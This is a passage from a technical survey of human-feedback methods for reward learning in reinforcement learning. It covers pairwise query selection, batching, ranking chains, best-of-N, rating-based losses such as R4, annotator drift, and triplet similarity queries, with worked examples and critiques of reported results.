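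Information gain is a more careful measure. Let $H(p)$ be the number of bits in a yes/no answer that has probability $p$ of being yes. If $K$ models give the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$, with an average of $\bar p$, the expected gain is

$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k).$$

Suppose one model gives A a 90% chance and another gives it 10%. The average is 50%, so the first term is 1 bit. Each model's prediction is far from 50%, so the second term is only 0.47 bits, and the gain is 0.53 bits. If both models predict 50%, perhaps because the clips are almost identical, the gain is zero. A selector that chose pairs only by how close the average prediction is to 50% would rate these two pairs equally, even though a person could probably answer only the first confidently.

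The measured benefit of selecting queries by disagreement varies by task. Christiano and colleagues compared it with random selection, using 700 simulated labels on the robot tasks and 5,500 on the games, and found that it made performance worse on some tasks.

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested pair selection on fixed sets of recorded behaviour. Their algorithm picked pairs from the recordings, learned a reward from the labels, and trained a policy without letting the agent act again. In the table, 100 is the performance of a policy trained on the true reward and 0 is that of a random policy. The labels are simulated, and each score is an average of three runs.

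| Task | Random pairs | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
| Running cheetah | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 |

Disagreement beat random selection on four of the five tasks and lost clearly on merging traffic. Shin and colleagues conclude that it won on all five, which doesn't match these figures. The mazes needed only 10 to 15 preferences and the cheetah about 200, so good selection may help even with very few labels. The way of measuring uncertainty also matters. These results come from an ensemble of separate reward models. Getting varied predictions from one network by randomly switching off parts of it takes less computation, but it did worse than random selection on most of the five tasks.

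Shin and colleagues chose these tasks because learning a reward made a real difference to performance. On many other standard datasets, it made almost no difference. With one set of hopper recordings, for example, a policy scored 1,152 when it trained on the true reward and 1,193 when every reward had the same value. A method that seems to need very few labels on such a dataset may not have learned anything from those labels.

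Shin and colleagues also ran a pilot with six people. Each person labelled 100 random pairs, and active selection then chose from those. On the medium maze, selecting by disagreement gave the best policy, which scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 for the true reward and 30 to 35 for constant rewards. All six people's labels combined worked better than most individuals' labels did alone, and they suspect that 100 pairs per person gave the selector too few to choose from. The pilot can't show that selection saves human effort, because people labelled the whole pool before selection began.

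Tung and colleagues avoid the limits of a fixed pool of clips by creating new ones. Their system represents a range of guesses about what the person wants as different weights on the features. It takes several widely differing guesses, plans the best behaviour for each, and looks for the two behaviours whose comparison would give the most information. It also changes the surroundings, for instance by moving objects on a table or turning a grass path into gravel, until the guesses lead to clearly different behaviour.

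In a user study of CRED, 25 people each answered six questions per task with each of three methods. The researchers told participants what the robot should avoid and measured the correlation between the learned reward and the intended one. For a robot carrying a cup across a table, the median correlation was 0.97 with CRED, 0.75 with random clips in random surroundings, and 0.51 with a method based on the current best guess. For a delivery robot, the figures were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.38. All of CRED's advantages were statistically significant except the one over random clips on the table task. These are good results for real annotators with so few questions, though CRED needs a simulator whose surroundings it can change and a short list of relevant features.

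### Asking questions in batches

Choosing each pair based on all earlier answers uses labels efficiently, but people may have to wait after each answer while the system updates its estimate of the reward and searches for the next question. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, note that participants in an earlier study complained about the speed of such a system. They propose choosing questions in batches. With batches of ten, 200 questions need 20 updates instead of 200, and several annotators can work on the same batch.

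Batching saves computation and waiting time, but it may require more labels, because the last question in a batch is chosen before the first is answered. The ten highest-scoring pairs may also be nearly the same question. Biyik and colleagues therefore look for batches that are both informative and varied, using a determinantal point process, a probability distribution over sets that gives varied sets higher probability. In its standard form, the weight of a set of two equally informative questions is proportional to $1 - s^2$, where $s$ is their similarity. A similarity of 0.9 gives a weight of 0.19 and a similarity of 0.1 gives 0.99, so the second set is about five times as likely.

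If an annotator is paid by the hour, a wait of ten seconds between questions costs more than the three to five seconds she needs to answer. Any project that selects pairs actively should include that wait in its estimate of the labelling cost.

### Several pairs from one judgement

If a labeller prefers clip A to clip B and B to C, one can infer that they prefer A to C without asking. *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses such inferences to give the reward model extra pairs. Its sequential method compares each new clip with the one shown just before it, while its root method compares each new clip with the best so far.

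In the block-pushing example, A is better than B and B is better than C. If the clips arrive in the order B, C, A, the sequential method compares B with C, then C with A. The answers show that C is the worst but leave A and B unranked. The root method also starts by comparing B with C, but then keeps B and compares it with A. Since A beats B and B beats C, these two answers rank all three clips.

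It is easy to work out how many pairs the root method yields. After $n$ clips in random order, the next one is the best so far with probability $1/(n+1)$, in which case it beats all $n$ earlier clips. Otherwise, the answer adds only one pair. The average number of pairs added is therefore

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\cdot n + \frac{n}{n+1}\cdot 1 = \frac{2n}{n+1},$$

which approaches two as the chain grows. Ten answers give 16 pairs on average, and 100 give 192. The sequential method gives about 13 and 139.

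Like pairs derived from ratings, these extra pairs add no information. The root method's questions also become more predictable as the chain grows. After nine clips, the best so far has a 90% chance of beating the tenth, so that answer carries only 0.47 bits. Ten answers carry about 6.6 bits in total, compared with up to ten bits from ten unrelated pairs. But the annotator sees only 11 different clips instead of 20. If she doesn't have to rewatch the current best clip each time, she gives about 0.60 bits per clip watched, compared with at most 0.50 for unrelated pairs. By this measure, chains of around four answers are the most efficient and very long ones are wasteful.

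With simulated annotators, the root method raised the average reward by 29% on movement tasks and the success rate by 25% on object-handling tasks. With real people, Hwang and colleagues also report better rewards and more satisfied users. Their calculation assumes that preferences never contradict each other, and one mistaken answer can spread to other pairs. If the worst of 11 clips comes last and an annotator mistakenly prefers it to the best, all ten pairs that include it will be wrong.

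Groupwise comparison instead gets extra pairs by asking the user to compare two groups of clips at once. The interface built by Kompatscher and colleagues arranges clips in a circular chart, with similar behaviour close together. The user picks two groups, removes any clips that don't belong, and says which group is better. If the groups contain eight and five clips, the system turns that judgement into eight pairs. Matching every clip in one group with every clip in the other would produce 40, but the team found that policies trained that way often got stuck on mediocre behaviour.

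Ten people with experience of reinforcement learning spent 21 minutes comparing groups with this interface and 21 minutes comparing single pairs. They gave 86.7% more preferences with groups, and 10.8% of these were wrong, compared with 12.8% for single pairs. The average reward of the resulting policies was 60.9% higher, but with only ten people the difference wasn't statistically significant. Participants found the group interface harder to use, and training on both tools took 30 minutes.

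The paper's main result, a 69% gain in policy return, comes from simulated annotators that picked groups by looking up the clips' true average returns, which a person could only estimate by eye. In a second simulation, every method received the same number of preferences. Comparing groups chosen by an algorithm led to significantly worse policies than comparing single pairs. When the simulated user chose the groups, the policies were slightly better than with single pairs, but not significantly. Groupwise comparison therefore seems to save time mainly by producing more preferences per minute, and each preference may be less useful unless the user chooses the groups well.

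### Picking the best of several

An annotator can also pick the best of $N$ clips. The system then pairs the winner with either a randomly chosen clip from the rest or the worst one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, studied how large $N$ should be, using replies from language models.

When the winner is the best of $N$ random replies, a larger $N$ makes the winner better. The best of two beats about 67% of all replies on average, and the best of 16 beats about 94%. The reward model can then learn the difference between winners and losers from fewer labels, but few of its training pairs compare two middling replies. The paper concludes that a large $N$ helps when labels are scarce and that a small $N$ is better when they are plentiful. On artificial data, best-of-two matched or beat every larger $N$ with 8,192 or more labels.

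On real prompts, 2,048 best-of-16 labels gave the same accuracy as 8,192 best-of-two labels. Another reward model supplied the labels. A person would have to read twice as many replies to produce the best-of-16 set (32,768 rather than 16,384), even though it has a quarter as many labels. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that finding the best of $N$ takes only about $\log_2 N$ comparisons, which would be four for 16 replies. But that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which takes $N - 1$ comparisons, or 15.

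With video clips, best-of-16 would therefore require fewer labels but double the watching time. Pukdee and colleagues point out that it makes more sense for still images, where a person can take in many options at a glance.

### Graded answers

A binary preference records a narrow win and an overwhelming one in the same way. With a label of 1 for A, the loss keeps falling as the predicted gap between the clips widens. A graded answer can set a target for that gap. If "slightly better" becomes a label of 0.73 and "much better" becomes 0.95, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1 in the first case and 2.9 in the second. An answer on a five-point scale can also carry more information than a two-way choice, and the annotator has no more to watch.

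Graded preferences did better than plain ones in the work that Kharyal and colleagues describe, but people may differ on where "slightly better" ends and "much better" begins, so graded answers bring back some of the differences in personal standards that plain comparisons avoid. More detailed labels don't always help the reward model. When Christiano and colleagues trained theirs on the true return of each clip instead of comparisons, it did much worse on the robot tasks, probably because returns varied so widely in size. On the Atari games, neither kind of label was consistently better.

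*Comparing Comparisons*, a workshop paper, introduces the distinguishability query, a way to measure the strength of a preference without a scale. The annotator sees two pairs of clips, says which pair is easier to compare, and gives a preference for that pair only. The easier pair presumably has the larger gap in quality, so the first answer gives the reward model information about strength. The query yields up to two bits from four clips, the same rate per clip as two ordinary comparisons, but people never have to give a preference for the harder pair. The paper reports faster learning on standard benchmarks, but the query needs a timed trial with people, since the time spent watching four clips could easily cancel out the benefit.

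### How pairwise labelling fails

The most familiar problem is near-identical clips, which lead to ties, slow answers, and choices that change when the same pair is shown again. A tie button lets annotators avoid guessing, which seems to do more harm than a recorded tie. The rule for selecting pairs can also help. Information gain gives a low score to pairs on which every reward model is undecided, and a distinguishability query lets the annotator skip whichever of two pairs is harder to judge.

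Ties also occur when two clips are equally bad, mostly in the first rounds, when the agent can't do anything yet. These ties don't show that both clips are bad. In Atari games where points are rare, simulated annotators often compared pairs in which neither clip scored. Christiano and colleagues found that ties were still useful as long as they weren't too common.

The better remedy is to reward partial progress. When people were asked to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot was standing upright, their labels clearly outperformed the simulated ones. The comparisons still need to cover more than the obvious steps. Kompatscher and colleagues give the example of a robot that should learn to walk but learns to stand still, because its annotators only ever prefer standing to lying down. Annotators should also see pairs such as crawling forward and lying still.

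Inconsistent cycles are harder to notice. If an annotator prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of returns can fit all three answers, so the Bradley–Terry model ends up treating the clips as equal. Some cycles are just the result of mistakes. If each answer is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others, the chance of a cycle among three clips is

$$(1-e)^2 e + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e).$$

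At the 12% error rate estimated earlier for the plain robot-video interface, about 10.6% of three-clip sets should produce a cycle. A project could check this by asking about all three pairs in 50 sets, where it should expect around five cycles. If it finds 15, people are probably judging different pairs by different standards, such as speed in one and posture in another, and clearer instructions would help more than extra labels. Sequential ranking hides this problem because it infers the third answer instead of asking for it, so projects that use it should also ask annotators about some of the inferred pairs.

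The last problem comes from active selection, because the pairs that would improve a reward model most can be hard for people to judge. In the navigation simulations by Tung and colleagues, random clips in random surroundings did about as well as CRED. Many of these clips never reached the goal, which didn't matter when a program compared them, but people found them harder to compare. People rated the random clips a median of 4.5 out of 7 for ease, compared with 6 for CRED's clips, and reported less mental effort with CRED.

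To detect this, a project can mix random pairs in with the selected ones and compare the two groups. If the selected pairs produce more ties, slower answers and more changes of mind, they are losing part of their theoretical advantage. Doubling the error rate from 10% to 20% cuts the information in an answer from 0.53 bits to 0.28, so a selected pair with the higher error rate would have to be almost twice as informative in other respects to match a random pair.

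## Sorting trajectories into ordered categories

An annotator who sorts clips into categories sees one clip at a time, so no one has to select pairs. But she has to apply the same standard to every clip, and most of the difficulties with this format arise because standards differ between people or change over time.

### The procedure

1. Choose the categories and describe each one by what happens in the clip. The guidance in the human study by Kharyal and colleagues put a one-legged robot that falls immediately at the bottom, then one that stands briefly before falling, one that hops once, and one that hops several times without falling. Those four descriptions would work as categories.
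2. Show the annotator a few anchor clips for each category and let her practise.
3. Show one clip at a time, and let her replay it, or skip it if she is unsure. Clips must be long enough to judge. Kharyal and colleagues found 50 steps of hopping too short, so they showed up to 200.
4. Check for drift by mixing anchor clips back in and seeing whether she puts them in the same category again. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes repeated questions of this kind as a way to estimate how much a person's answers vary.
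5. Fit the reward model to the ratings. In online training, steps 3 to 5 then repeat with new clips.

### From categories to a reward

The method that White and colleagues call rating-based reinforcement learning starts from the predicted return $\hat R$ of each clip, as pairwise methods do. It rescales the returns so that the lowest in the data becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

$$x = \frac{\hat R - \hat R_{\min}}{\hat R_{\max} - \hat R_{\min}}.$$

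It then divides this range into $n$ categories, with boundaries $0 = b_0 \le b_1 \le \dots \le b_n = 1$ that match the annotator's own proportions. If she called 30 of 100 clips bad, the first boundary goes halfway between the 30th and 31st lowest returns, whichever clips those happen to be. The probability that she puts a clip in category $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{-k(x-b_i)(x-b_{i+1})}}{\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} e^{-k(x-b_j)(x-b_{j+1})}},$$

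where $k$ controls how sharply the probability changes near a boundary. The product $(x-b_i)(x-b_{i+1})$ is negative only when $x$ lies between the two boundaries, so the category whose range contains the clip gets the highest probability. The loss for the clip is $-\ln P$ for the category that the annotator actually chose.

Suppose she rates three clips as bad, two as fair and one as good. The reward model currently predicts returns of 2, 4, 5, 7, 10 and 12, which rescale to 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. The category boundaries are 0.4 and 0.9. The table shows what happens to the clip at 0.5 when $k = 30$, the value White and colleagues use to illustrate the formula.

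| Category she chose | Range | Predicted probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 to 0.4 | 0.063 | 2.77 |
| Fair | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.936 | 0.07 |
| Good | 0.9 to 1 | 0.0007 | 7.27 |

If she called the clip fair, there is almost nothing to correct. If she called it good, the large loss pushes its return up.

With only two categories and a boundary at $b$, the formula simplifies to

$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(x-b)}}.$$

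This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula, with the boundary in place of the second clip. A rating of "good" therefore affects the reward model like a preference for this clip over an imaginary one that is only just good enough.

The probability of a middle category peaks roughly when the return is in the middle of that category's range. White and colleagues write that this is true of categories in general, but it is not true of the top and bottom ones. In their illustration with five equal categories, the probability of the top category is 0.76 in the middle of its range and 0.92 at the top. The loss therefore bunches the returns of middling clips together and pushes those of the best clips towards the maximum.

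Like preferences, these ratings don't fix an absolute level for the reward, because of the rescaling. But the boundaries show where good behaviour begins on the model's scale.

### Simulated results on Walker and Quadruped

White and colleagues first tested the method with simulated ratings in equal bands. They used 1,000 queries on Walker, a two-legged robot, and 2,000 on Quadruped, a four-legged one, and averaged the results over ten runs. For each query, they picked the clip on which several reward models' predictions differed most.

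On Walker, policies improved as categories were added, and with five or six categories, ratings outperformed the same number of pairwise preferences. On Quadruped, ratings outperformed preferences with two or three categories, but adding more made the policies worse. White and colleagues suspect that the evenly spaced bands didn't suit that task.

A follow-up from the same group casts doubt on the Quadruped result. *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rose, White and colleagues, 2025), a work in progress, used simulated ratings to compare two and six categories at five values of $k$. The returns below are for $k = 1$.

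| Task | Two categories | Six categories | Values of $k$ at which six did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 923 | 931 | 5 of 5 |
| Quadruped | 149 | 478 | 5 of 5 |
| Cheetah | 481 | 413 | 1 of 5 |

Here Quadruped gained the most from extra categories, though its results varied widely between runs. On Walker, changing only the learning rate also moved the best number of categories between four and six, with three runs per setting. The harm that White and colleagues saw on Quadruped may therefore have come from their training settings rather than the task.

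Rose and colleagues recommend starting with $k = 1$, which produces low-confidence predictions. With two categories and a boundary at 0.5, the predicted probability of "good" never rises above 0.62, even for the best clip in the data. This may help when some ratings are wrong, because no single rating can produce a large loss.

### Ranks instead of boundaries

R4, the method that Kharyal and colleagues propose, learns from the same kind of ratings but needs neither boundaries nor $k$. The name is short for Ranked Return Regression for Reinforcement Learning. One training step works as follows:

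1. Draw one trajectory at random from each category.
2. Add up the reward model's scores to get the predicted return of each trajectory.
3. Rank the trajectories by predicted return, counting from 0 for the lowest.
4. Take the average squared difference between these ranks and the annotator's categories, also counted from 0.

In their example, the three trajectories have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, and the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is

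$$\frac{(0-1)^2 + (2-2)^2 + (1-0)^2}{3} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

The best trajectory is in the right place, but the other two are in the wrong order, so training raises the return of the first and lowers that of the third.

R4 uses soft ranks, which change smoothly with the returns. Ordinary ranks don't provide a useful gradient for training, because a small change in a return usually leaves every rank the same. For returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, the ordinary ranks are 1, 0 and 2, and Kharyal and colleagues give 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5 as an example of soft ranks. Each update combines 64 draws to steady the training. Each draw contains at most one trajectory from each category, so the loss doesn't force returns within a category together.

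### What the guarantees assume

Kharyal and colleagues prove that the reward functions with the lowest possible loss are exactly those that correctly order every pair of trajectories from different categories. The loss used by White and colleagues has no such guarantee, because it favours particular points within each range and so can rule out the reward function the annotator has in mind.

The proof assumes that the ratings contain no errors and follow one fixed reward function, that the reward model can represent this function, and that the soft ranks equal the ordinary ones. A second theorem lets each rank be wrong by a small amount, as long as the error stays below

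$$\frac{\sqrt{2n} - 2}{n - 2},$$

which is 0.45 for three categories and 0.31 for ten. The soft ranks in the example above miss by up to 0.7, but lighter smoothing gives exact ranks in most cases. The assumption of error-free ratings is much harder to satisfy. The theorems also cover only the rated trajectories and don't guarantee correct scores for new behaviour.

The paper shows that when annotators make errors, the loss pulls each trajectory's rank towards its average rating. Suppose annotators put a good clip in the top category (2) 70% of the time and in the bottom one (0) 30% of the time, while a fair clip always gets a 1. The good clip averages 1.4, so it still ranks above the fair clip even though 30% of its ratings are badly wrong. The order fails only if the errors reverse the averages. In practice, most clips get a single rating, so the reward model has to average over similar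 clips.

In a simulated test on a balancing task, Kharyal and colleagues moved some of the ratings one category up or down. R4 with 80% of the ratings moved did about as well as the older method with 10% moved. This is impressive, but upward and downward moves were equally likely, so the average rating of a middling clip stayed correct. The test doesn't cover an annotator who gradually becomes stricter and so makes errors in one direction.

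### R4 against preference methods

Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with the method of White and colleagues and with three preference-learning algorithms, PEBBLE, SURF and QPA. Every method received the same number of simulated labels. The table gives final returns averaged over five runs. For preference learning, it shows only the best of the three algorithms on each task.

| Task | R4 | White and colleagues' method | Best preference algorithm |
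|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 737 | 77 | 627 |
| Walker, standing | 594 | 239 | 293 |
| Cheetah, running | 748 | 111 | 502 |
| Quadruped, walking | 501 | 438 | 142 |
| Quadruped, running | 451 | 467 | 215 |
| Humanoid, standing | 537 | 5 | 30 |

R4 beat every preference algorithm on all six tasks. Those algorithms would also have required twice as many viewings by a person, because each preference compares two clips.

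However, the simulated ratings were much finer than those people usually give. On the walking task, the program sorted the first 40 clips into 16 categories and later ones into ten, with exact boundaries. Across the tasks, it used between 10 and 17 categories. A rating with ten equally common categories carries up to 3.3 bits, compared with one bit for a preference, so some of R4's advantage comes from an annotator that makes fine distinctions without error. A fairer test would give the program about six categories and let it make mistakes near the boundaries.

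R4 also chose its clips and timed its questions differently from the other methods. Without those changes, R4 did about as well on two of three tasks, so they probably don't explain most of the gap.

The reward models behind these policies didn't always rank behaviour better. On the cheetah task, R4's learned reward scored 0.60 for agreement with the true reward, on a scale from -1 to 1. The preference algorithms scored 0.81 to 0.88 but trained worse policies. Each score used trajectories from that method's own training, though, so the methods weren't ranking the same behaviour.

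### Eight people rating two robots

The human study tested R4 on ratings from four men and four women, at least seven of whom worked in computing. Seven rated clips of Reacher, a robot arm that should move to a target and stay there, and six rated clips of a hopping robot. After instructions and practice, they rated 159 clips of the arm and 115 of the hopping robot. They could add a lower category if they saw a worse clip. The whole session took about an hour.

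The researchers then randomly drew 100 ratings per person and task, trained five reward models on them, and trained a policy on each model. Both methods used the same ratings.

| Task | Final return with R4 | Final return with White and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher | -27.7 | -44.6 |
| Hopper | 1,410 | 724 |

Higher is better in both rows, and both differences were statistically significant. R4 did better even though the participants' scales ranged from 4 to 12 categories and were often very uneven. The policy needed only 100 ratings, which is encouraging for anyone who can collect only a few. However, the movements were fairly simple, and the clips came from an agent that had already trained on the true reward, so they included good behaviour that an untrained agent might take a long time to produce.

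Participants reported an average workload of 2.05 out of 7, with 2.29 for both mental demand and effort. The team introduced the survey after the first three participants had finished, so the averages cover at most five people. More importantly, nobody in the study gave preferences, so the low workload shows that these participants found rating easy, but it can't show that rating is easier than comparing. The side-by-side sessions run by White and colleagues are better evidence on that question.

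### How many categories to use

Each answer carries more information when there are more categories, but only if the annotator can tell neighbouring categories apart. In the study by White and colleagues, one of the researchers rated cheetah clips using each number of categories from two to eight, with three runs for each. Three to seven categories worked better than two or eight. White and colleagues suggest that people struggle to give each category a clear meaning when there are too many. Participants in the R4 study could choose how many categories to use, and used just over six on average.

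The best number of categories also depends on the task. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) took its ratings from an AI model that can interpret images. Two categories worked best for sweeping a puck into a hole, which either happens or doesn't. Three worked best for opening a drawer, which can be partly open. Four did worse than the best choice on both tasks. An AI model's confusions may differ from a person's, but for human raters too, a category should be worth having if someone can describe what separates it from the next.

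The choice of loss can make the number of categories matter less. On the robot-arm task, R4 performed about equally well with different numbers of simulated categories, while the older method's performance depended heavily on the number. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) treats each rating both as a category and as a point on a numerical scale, and learns how to weight the two approaches. Across six environments, this did better than using either approach alone or fixing the weights in advance.

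Four or five categories, each with a written description, are a sensible start for human annotators. A pilot can show whether any should be merged or split. If an annotator often puts a clip in a neighbouring category when shown it again, merging the two categories loses little information. If nearly all clips land in one category, splitting it would help more than adding a new one at either end of the scale.

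### Uneven categories

Early in training, most clips are bad, and Luu and colleagues show how this can ruin a reward model. Some training batches contain clips from only one category, so they provide no basis for setting the boundaries between categories. If 5% of the clips are good, for example, a random batch of 32 contains no good clip about 19% of the time. Trained on such batches, the model learns to predict the most common category for almost every clip.

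Their remedy has two parts. Every batch includes clips from all the categories, and the loss gives more weight to the rare ones. They also replace the logarithmic loss with the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the label, which works out as

$$2\,(1 - P),$$

where $P$ is the probability of the category the annotator chose. This never exceeds 2. In the six-clip example, a mistaken rating of "good" would cost 2.0 instead of 7.27, so it would do less damage.

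The new loss and the balanced batches both helped, but the loss helped more. Balancing helped particularly on the puck and drawer tasks. Luu and colleagues also tried assuming a fixed 10% rate of random errors, much as Christiano and colleagues had done for preferences, but this did not help.

R4 always draws one trajectory from each category, which balances the categories automatically but can give one rating too much influence. If a category contains a single trajectory, that trajectory appears in every draw, while one in a category of 60 appears in one draw in 60 on average. A mistake in rating the single trajectory would therefore affect every training step. Checking the smallest categories by hand before training, and merging any that contain only one or two trajectories with a neighbour, can reduce this risk.

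Choosing better clips to rate also helps. In its online version, R4 takes a third of its queries from the 30% of recent trajectories with the highest predicted returns and the rest from the other 70%. This sampling can help fill the upper categories even when the reward model is rough.

### Different personal scales

Two annotators can agree completely about which clips are better and still give very different ratings, because they set different thresholds for each category. Suppose they rank 100 clips identically, but one calls the top 40 good and the other only the top ten. Pooling their labels as though "good" meant the same thing to both would create 30 apparent disagreements.

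This problem is present when annotators rate the same clips but use the categories in different proportions. If they still order the clips similarly, each annotator needs her own category boundaries. The method of White and colleagues can provide these while training a single reward model on everyone's ratings. With R4, each draw should come from one person's ratings. The R4 study used separate reward models for each participant, so its results don't show how well R4 works on pooled ratings.

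If annotators see different clips, they may use the categories in different proportions only because one of them saw better behaviour. Having them all label a shared set of perhaps 20 clips shows whether their standards also differ. If they order the shared clips differently, they probably want different things from the agent, and adjusting the category boundaries won't fix that. The project team then has to decide whose standard to follow, or write clearer category descriptions.

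### Standards that shift as the agent improves

Annotators may judge the same clip more harshly in later rounds. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), a study of people who gave an agent numerical feedback while it learned, proposes that people reward the agent for trying at first and later expect it to reach the goal. On tasks that needed longer planning and more exploration, similar behaviour received inconsistent scores. This is consistent with rising standards, but careless scoring could produce the same pattern.

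Some early generosity may even be deliberate. White and colleagues suggest that annotators could give high ratings to clips containing rare states to encourage the agent to explore. But those ratings cause errors if they stay in the data. If someone rates a clumsy first step good in round one and a steady walk fair in round ten, the ratings put the two in the wrong order. More ratings from the same person won't correct this, because the average itself is wrong, and R4 tolerates errors only if the averages are in the right order.

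Anchor clips can separate drift from random error. Suppose an annotator rates 20 anchors at the start and again after several rounds, and ten of them change category. If five move up and five down, she is probably inconsistent near the boundaries, but if nine of the ten move down, she has almost certainly become stricter, since chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time.

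The simplest remedy is to rate the old clips again, which takes about seven minutes per 100 clips at the speed White and colleagues measured. Another is to compare only ratings from the same round, in line with *Pref-GUIDE*, which turns numerical feedback into preferences. The anchors can then link one round to the next.

R4 can also change its categories during training. The simulated annotator started with several fine categories for poor behaviour, then merged them as better behaviour appeared. It added a new category when a clip fell outside the existing range. For a human annotator, adding "very good" above "good" is safer than raising the standard for "good", because the old ratings keep their meaning.

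### Differences within a category

Once most clips are good, ratings do little to help the agent improve. This is likely happening if the top category keeps filling up while annotators can still easily pick the better of two clips in it. White and colleagues acknowledge that their method learns a less refined reward than preferences do. They propose starting with ratings to get a quick overall picture, then using preferences to refine it. At the speed they measured, fifty comparisons within the top category would take about six minutes.

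R4 should suit this combination well. Its loss lets returns vary freely within a category, so the comparisons can determine their order, whereas the older loss favours particular points in each range. Without the comparisons, R4 cannot rank two clips that are both rated good. Kharyal and colleagues did not test the combination.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) combines the two kinds of label in a reward model for language-model replies. The model spreads its probability over a scale of ratings. A label of good, normal or bad directs that probability to one part of the scale, while a preference pushes the better reply above the worse one, so two good replies can still be ranked. Adding the quality labels to preferences changed average accuracy over four benchmarks by -0.1, -0.3, -0.3 and +0.7 percentage points for four model sizes. When one benchmark with known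 contamination was left out, all four models improved, but by at most one point. The two kinds of label can be combined, but these gains are too small to justify collecting both for every clip. Adding comparisons only where the categories no longer separate clips would require much less labelling.

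## Asking questions about three trajectories

With ratings and comparisons, the annotator judges how good a clip is. Some questions about three clips are instead meant to find out which aspects of behaviour people notice. A reward model that already has this information may need far fewer judgements of quality.

### Most alike, closer to an anchor, or ranked

Suppose we have three clips of a robot arm carrying a mug across a table with a laptop on it. In clip A, the arm keeps the mug low and well away from the laptop. In clip B, it does the same by a different route. In clip C, it lifts the mug high and carries it over the laptop.

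An annotator can answer three different questions about these clips:

- Which two are most alike? She would probably pick A and B.
- Is A more like B or C? Here A is the anchor, and she would probably pick B. *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel* (2011) uses this form.
- How do the three rank from best to worst? The answer depends on what she wants.

If the mug is full, passing over the laptop is a mistake, and C comes last. But *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a scenario in which the kitchen is smoky and the mug is empty, so the user wants the arm high above the table and close to the laptop. C is then the best clip. The similarity answers are the same in both cases, so they can't show which behaviour is good. If the annotator already knows that the anchor is good, however, closeness to it is a sign of quality.

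Picking the two most similar trajectories also answers two anchor questions. If A and B are the closest pair, A is closer to B than to C, and B is closer to A than to C. The answer does not show whether C is closer to A or to B.

### SIRL: similarity first, preferences later

SIRL, short for Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning, collects the two kinds of information separately:

1. An annotator watches three trajectories and picks the two most alike.
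2. A neural network turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers, called its representation, which works like a position on a map. Training moves similar trajectories together and the odd one out away from them.
3. The network then stays fixed, and a user compares pairs of trajectories.
4. A small reward model learns from those preferences with the Bradley–Terry formula. Its input is the representation instead of the raw recording.

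A new user only needs steps 3 and 4, as does an old user whose preferences have changed.

In step 2, let $d(A,B)$ be the squared distance between the representations of A and B. If the annotator picks A and B as most alike, the loss is

$$\max(d(A,B) - d(A,C) + \alpha,\, 0) + \max(d(A,B) - d(B,C) + \alpha,\, 0),$$

where $\alpha$ is a margin. Suppose $d(A,B)$ is 1, $d(A,C)$ is 1.5, $d(B,C)$ is 4 and the margin is 1. C is already far enough from B, so that part of the loss is zero. It is too close to A, which adds 0.5, so training pushes A and C apart and pulls A and B together.

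Bobu and colleagues first tested this with simulated annotators on two tasks. One was a small grid world, in which a trajectory consists of 19 numbers. The other was a simulated robot arm near a laptop and a person, with 2,037 numbers per trajectory. Four features determined the reward in each task. For the arm, they were its height above the table, the tilt of the cup, and the distances to the laptop and the person. The simulated annotator compared trajectories on these features, but the network received only the raw numbers.

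The team trained representations on 100 to 1,000 answers to similarity questions. They then trained reward models for 20 simulated preferences, using 10 to 190 comparisons for each, and measured how often the models predicted further choices correctly. For comparison, they trained other representations on the same number of preferences, trained one without labels, and left one network with random weights.

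With 1,000 similarity answers, SIRL gave the most accurate reward models on both tasks. On the grid, 100 answers worked about as well as 1,000, but on the arm 100 were too few to help. The random network often did better than networks trained on preferences. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a network trained on preferences can learn features that only happen to correlate with one person's choices, which is worse than starting with no learned features.

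The comparison gives each method the same number of queries, but SIRL's first stage uses three clips per query instead of two, so a person would spend 50% more time watching. On the arm task, 1,000 queries require 3,000 clip viewings before the person gives any feedback on what the robot should do.

### Ten people and one shared representation

The human study used a simpler version of the arm task, in which only the distances to the table and the laptop mattered. Ten people, most with a technical background, each answered 100 similarity questions. Each then received a scenario with its own preference and compared 100 pairs of trajectories. The team pooled the 1,000 similarity answers to train one representation, then trained a separate reward model for each person on 70 of that person's comparisons and tested it on the other 30.

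The representation from people's answers predicted the two features about twice as well as a random network. It also led to more accurate reward models, although the gain was much smaller than in simulation (p = 0.025). In a further test, the team trained the representation on nine people's similarity answers and used it to learn a tenth person's preferences. This worked almost as well, and still better than the random network (p = 0.043). A project could therefore collect similarity answers from one group of annotators and use the representation for people who never gave any.

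The researchers told participants which two features mattered before they started, so the study doesn't show that similarity answers can uncover features nobody has named. The researchers also measured only how well the reward models predicted choices, which can be misleading, and never trained policies on them.

### When the first stage pays for itself

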